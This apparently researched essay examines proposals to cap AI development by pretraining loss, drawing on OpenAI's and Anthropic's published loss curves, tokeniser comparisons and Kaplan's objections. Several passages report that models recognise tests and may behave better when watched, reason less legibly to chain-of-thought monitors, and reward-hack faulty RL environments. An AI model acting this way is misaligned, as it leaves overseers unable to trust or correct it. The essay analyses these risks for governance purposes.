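Pretraining loss falls when a developer uses more compute and also when it finds better methods. If C is the training compute and M the combined multiplier of everything the developer has learned since some reference date, the scaling curve becomes

L = A × (M × C)^(−α) + E

A limit on L is therefore a limit on M × C, the effective compute of the run. As methods improve, a developer reaches the limit with fewer FLOP, so nobody has to estimate the rate of progress to keep the limit up to date, as they would with a compute threshold.

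A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency. In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published their companies' pretraining losses and disagreed about whether to base limits on them.

### OpenAI's losses and the common limits

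Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. If a model assigns the next token a probability of p, a program can store that token in about −log2(p) bits, so better predictions make the compressed text smaller. The published figures are log-perplexities in natural logarithms, so dividing them by ln 2 (about 0.693) gives bits per token.

OpenAI measured its 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' curves.

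| Model | Log-perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 1.26 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 1.10 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 |
| Window where Pachocki expects new capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 0.98–1.01 |

Pachocki writes that a model with a pretraining loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and extrapolates that further "transformative capabilities" will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He doesn't predict what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The range is therefore a guess based on a trend. It is close to one bit per token, which has no special meaning because splitting text into tokens differently would change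 the figure.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the proposal that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Pachocki expects these monitors to work less well as loss falls, and models to recognise more often when they are being tested. The post also calls for shared standards for testing these models and challenging the arguments that they are safe, with the standards ready by the time the models are first used.

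Loss has practical advantages as a trigger. It summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't max out the way benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when stopping would still waste fairly little.

OpenAI hasn't proposed a specific number for the first limit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the post the most important thing the company had published in a while and linked it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies agreed to establish standards. But when critics raised technical problems, Boaz Barak of OpenAI and others replied that the post wasn't a specific proposal.

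### Why the losses fell faster in 2026

METR fitted OpenAI's figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Cotra and Denain report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model. According to 机器之心, METR's range for the speedup is roughly 4 to 10 times.

If OpenAI's pretraining loss keeps falling at the recent rate from the unreleased model's 0.732, it will reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take nearly two and a half years. A company that wants an agreement before the window opens may have only until early 2027.

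One explanation is that AI now does much of the research, and another is that OpenAI has trained larger models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page of forum posts, argues for a third, that two years of delayed work took effect at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI is widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply everything its researchers had learned in the meantime and use chips that earlier runs had not exploited. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months after Spud, enough time for another large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation unless another proves better, and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

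The shape of the curve supports gw's view. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress then came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. The old rate of 0.022 was measured while pretraining had stalled, so any recovery looks dramatic by comparison. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, log-perplexity fell by 0.229 in about four years, or 0.057 a year. The recent rate is less than three times that average.

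Anthropic's curve offers a comparison, because Kaplan published it in reply to Pachocki on December 4. 机器之心 reads these losses from Kaplan's chart:

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
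| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.020 a year between March 2023 and April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then until November 2026. The second rate may be a little high, because the last model is unreleased and the earlier ones are dated by release. This roughly twofold speedup is far smaller than OpenAI's sevenfold one. Anthropic's models are about as capable as OpenAI's, so it would be strange for the speedups to differ this much if AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's. A backlog at OpenAI explains the difference.

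That does not fully explain Anthropic's progress. METR found a speedup of about the same size, twofold, in Anthropic's AECI scores and attributed it mostly to AI, so AI-assisted research may well have contributed at both companies. The contribution of larger runs is harder to assess, and at OpenAI it overlaps with gw's account, since part of the delayed work was the scaling itself. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which would show how much of the fall came from scale. If the backlog explains the fall, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly in 2027 once the backlog is used up, whereas a feedback loop in research would keep the pace up. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

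A measurement flaw could also have caused the bend in the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits having only a small amount of held-out code. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer one makes longer tokens, loss per token would look worse from GPT-4o on, hiding some real progress in the flat part of the curve. This could make the later fall look more sudden, but it wouldn't create a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

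### Comparing losses between companies

OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732 and Anthropic's has 0.225, but each company tests on its own code, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic is far ahead. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, explains that readers can compare only how fast the two curves fall.

Even with identical test text, differences between tokenisers would make losses per token hard to compare. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Shorter tokens hold less information and are easier to predict, so the loss per token is lower even if the model is no better.

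The fix is to measure loss per character:

loss per character = loss per token / average characters per token

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,200 characters of code. Company A's tokeniser splits the code into 300 tokens and Company B's into 400.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Characters per token | 4 | 3 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Total loss on the text | 240 | 252 |
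| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Loss per token at a limit of 0.175 per character | 0.70 | 0.525 |

Under a common loss limit of 0.70 per token, Company B would already have to stop and Company A could continue, although A's model compresses the text better. A limit of 0.175 per character applies equally to both, and neither has reached it. Barak and the others who replied to critics said this adjustment wasn't hard. Davidmanheim accepts that OpenAI's wording allows it but thinks a company acting in good faith would have included it in the proposal, so that rivals didn't have to argue for it.

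A larger difficulty is agreeing on which text to use for measuring loss. A model trained on a lot of Python will predict Python well, even if another model is better at everything else. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared models trained on different data, so it scored them on benchmarks instead of loss to avoid this problem. An independent body could write or collect fresh text in many subjects and keep it secret, but it would still have to decide how much each subject counts. Every company would prefer a weighting that gives its own models a higher loss, because that would keep them further from the limit.

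### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but opposes using it alone as a limit on development, first because it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table's comparisons come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article. The AECI scores share a scale, but the two companies' losses do not.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
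| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Sonnet models would have looked identical by this measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, most of which came from reinforcement learning.

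These examples show that limiting loss alone would not be enough. A loss limit could still help, because capping the pretrained model may also cap what reinforcement learning can add to it. Nobody has published how far reinforcement learning can improve a model with a given pretraining loss. Lower loss also doesn't always bring a matching gain in the finished model's ability. METR found that OpenAI's ECI scores did not accelerate as much in 2026 as its pretraining losses did.

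Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measured loss. Loss usually drops near the end of pretraining, as the developer lowers the learning rate, so a company could change that schedule and record a higher loss. It could also add secondary training goals, train the model to predict text in some way other than token by token, or measure loss on text formatted differently from the training data. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the product after reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. To lower its score on a capability index, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor would have a fair chance of catching the lie.

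In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same criticism. Davidmanheim replies that perplexity is harder to distort than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset. Secret test text would prevent the easiest tricks, but the company would still control the learning-rate schedule and the training objective, so inspectors would have to examine the training recipe as well as the score. Companies also have legitimate reasons to change these settings, so it would be hard to prove that a change was meant to evade the limit.

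The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward riskier training. They could apply far more reinforcement learning to a smaller pretrained model, or move ordinary next-token prediction into a later training stage, where the limit doesn't apply. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic grading. A badly designed environment can reward a model for raising its score instead of doing the task, and intense training strengthens this behavior. Faulty environments have contributed to some recently reported incidents with misaligned models.

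Kaplan supports this objection by comparing four models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated audit (lower is better) were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better, which Kaplan interprets to mean that a more capable pretrained model generalises better from alignment training.

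The evidence is weak, as Kaplan admits. A comparison of four models from one company can't separate the effect of pretraining from everything else that varies with size. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its good score could partly reflect better behaviour under observation.

OpenAI fears the opposite risk. It found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic similarly found that its Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. Kaplan replies that pretraining also improves the models doing the monitoring, and judges that capping pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning uncapped would be more dangerous. Both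 risks are real, and neither company has published a measurement comparing them. A rule that covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning would avoid having to choose between these risks.

Kaplan's alternative would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's general capability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Embedded evaluators would test unreleased models. Kaplan also supports a pause of some days before a company uses a new frontier model in its own capabilities research, and says Anthropic will share data with OpenAI and others. This would give a fuller picture than loss alone, but it sets no number at which a company must stop, whereas Pachocki's proposal includes a commitment that a company could visibly break.

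### Gains that accumulate behind a limit

A limit on models doesn't stop the research that makes them cheaper to train. Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep accumulating algorithmic progress while they waited, and Lorica attributes a similar concern to Anthropic.

If efficiency improves 4x a year, each company's methods will be 16 times as efficient after a two-year limit as they were before it. If its stock of chips also grows 5x a year, its first run after the limit can use 400 times the effective compute of its last run before it. Testers would have no experience with any model in between. OpenAI's loss curve may be a mild example of such a jump. If gw is right, researchers kept improving their methods for two years while pretraining stood still, and the loss then fell further in about nine months than it had in the previous three years.

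The wait could well be long. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find a way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development.

Pachocki's idea of successive limits answers part of the objection. If the second limit is only slightly lower than the first, a developer has to stop again after a small step and can't use all its stored gains in one run. But this works only for companies that keep to the agreement. A thief with 10,000 chips who obtained a 16x improvement would gain the equivalent of 150,000 more chips without being bound by any limit. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole the accumulated methods, the pacing would probably end at once, because American companies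 would no longer dare to wait.

### Compute caps and deployment delays

Stein-Perlman and Lifland both prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research and development. A cap slows the search for new multipliers, so fewer accumulate. The growth equation for research can be used to estimate the effect roughly. If labour and experiments matter equally and a cap halves the compute for experiments, research slows to 71% of its previous pace. If AI agents do nearly all the labour and run on the same capped chips, the cap also halves the labour, and research slows to half its previous pace.

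Efficiency gains weaken a compute cap, which is measured in FLOP, but not a loss limit. As training and running AI take less compute, developers can run more experiments and better agents under the same cap, so regulators would have to keep lowering it. However, a cap restricts the compute used to find efficiency gains, while a loss limit restricts only the resulting models.

Stein-Perlman's second choice is a deployment delay, which lets a company train a new model but makes it wait before using the model for research. Amodei proposes a version of this as a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend that period substantially. Companies could still use older models for research, so the rule would slow recursive self-improvement but not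 stop it.

Lifland's team estimated how long several measures would delay the arrival of two kinds of AI, one that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates AI research, and one that can automate nearly all office work. The estimates are medians from the team's forecasting model, with very wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
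|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By contrast, in the team's model, delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks sets dangerous capabilities back by only 2 to 3 days, though the team thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The setback is small because research continues during the delay. At 4x a year, methods improve by about 17% in six weeks, so the later run uses better methods. A waiting period applies to each new AI model, so its delays add up.

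The estimates of the waiting period's effect are generous because Lifland's team assumed that it applied to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only "significantly greater capabilities". A company could release a series of modest upgrades and argue that none of them qualified. An agreed fall in loss per character would be a clearer sign of a new generation than a company's opinion, provided that a large gain from reinforcement learning also triggered the waiting period.

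### What Amodei's essays commit Anthropic to

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) dates the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* to September 2026. According to Amodei's sequel, the essay proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting embedded evaluators, and has since begun to do so.

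The second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, the speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development. Governments could block a company from releasing a dangerous model, training it, or using it internally. Amodei still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland's team disagrees and wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown.

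Anthropic has also taken steps that don't depend on a law. It will experiment with a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei wants the law to require. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

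Commenters on the forum disagreed about how much Anthropic was giving up by delaying. One asked whether it had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. The question is fair, because the curve that Kaplan published four days later includes an unreleased model from November with the lowest loss Anthropic has recorded. Another commenter thought that employees would expose a fake pause, and a third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

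The delay is a sacrifice if the next run would otherwise have started on those chips in November. Embedded evaluators could check this, but outsiders can't. The delay doesn't limit research or reinforcement learning, and Anthropic hasn't promised to stop at any particular loss.
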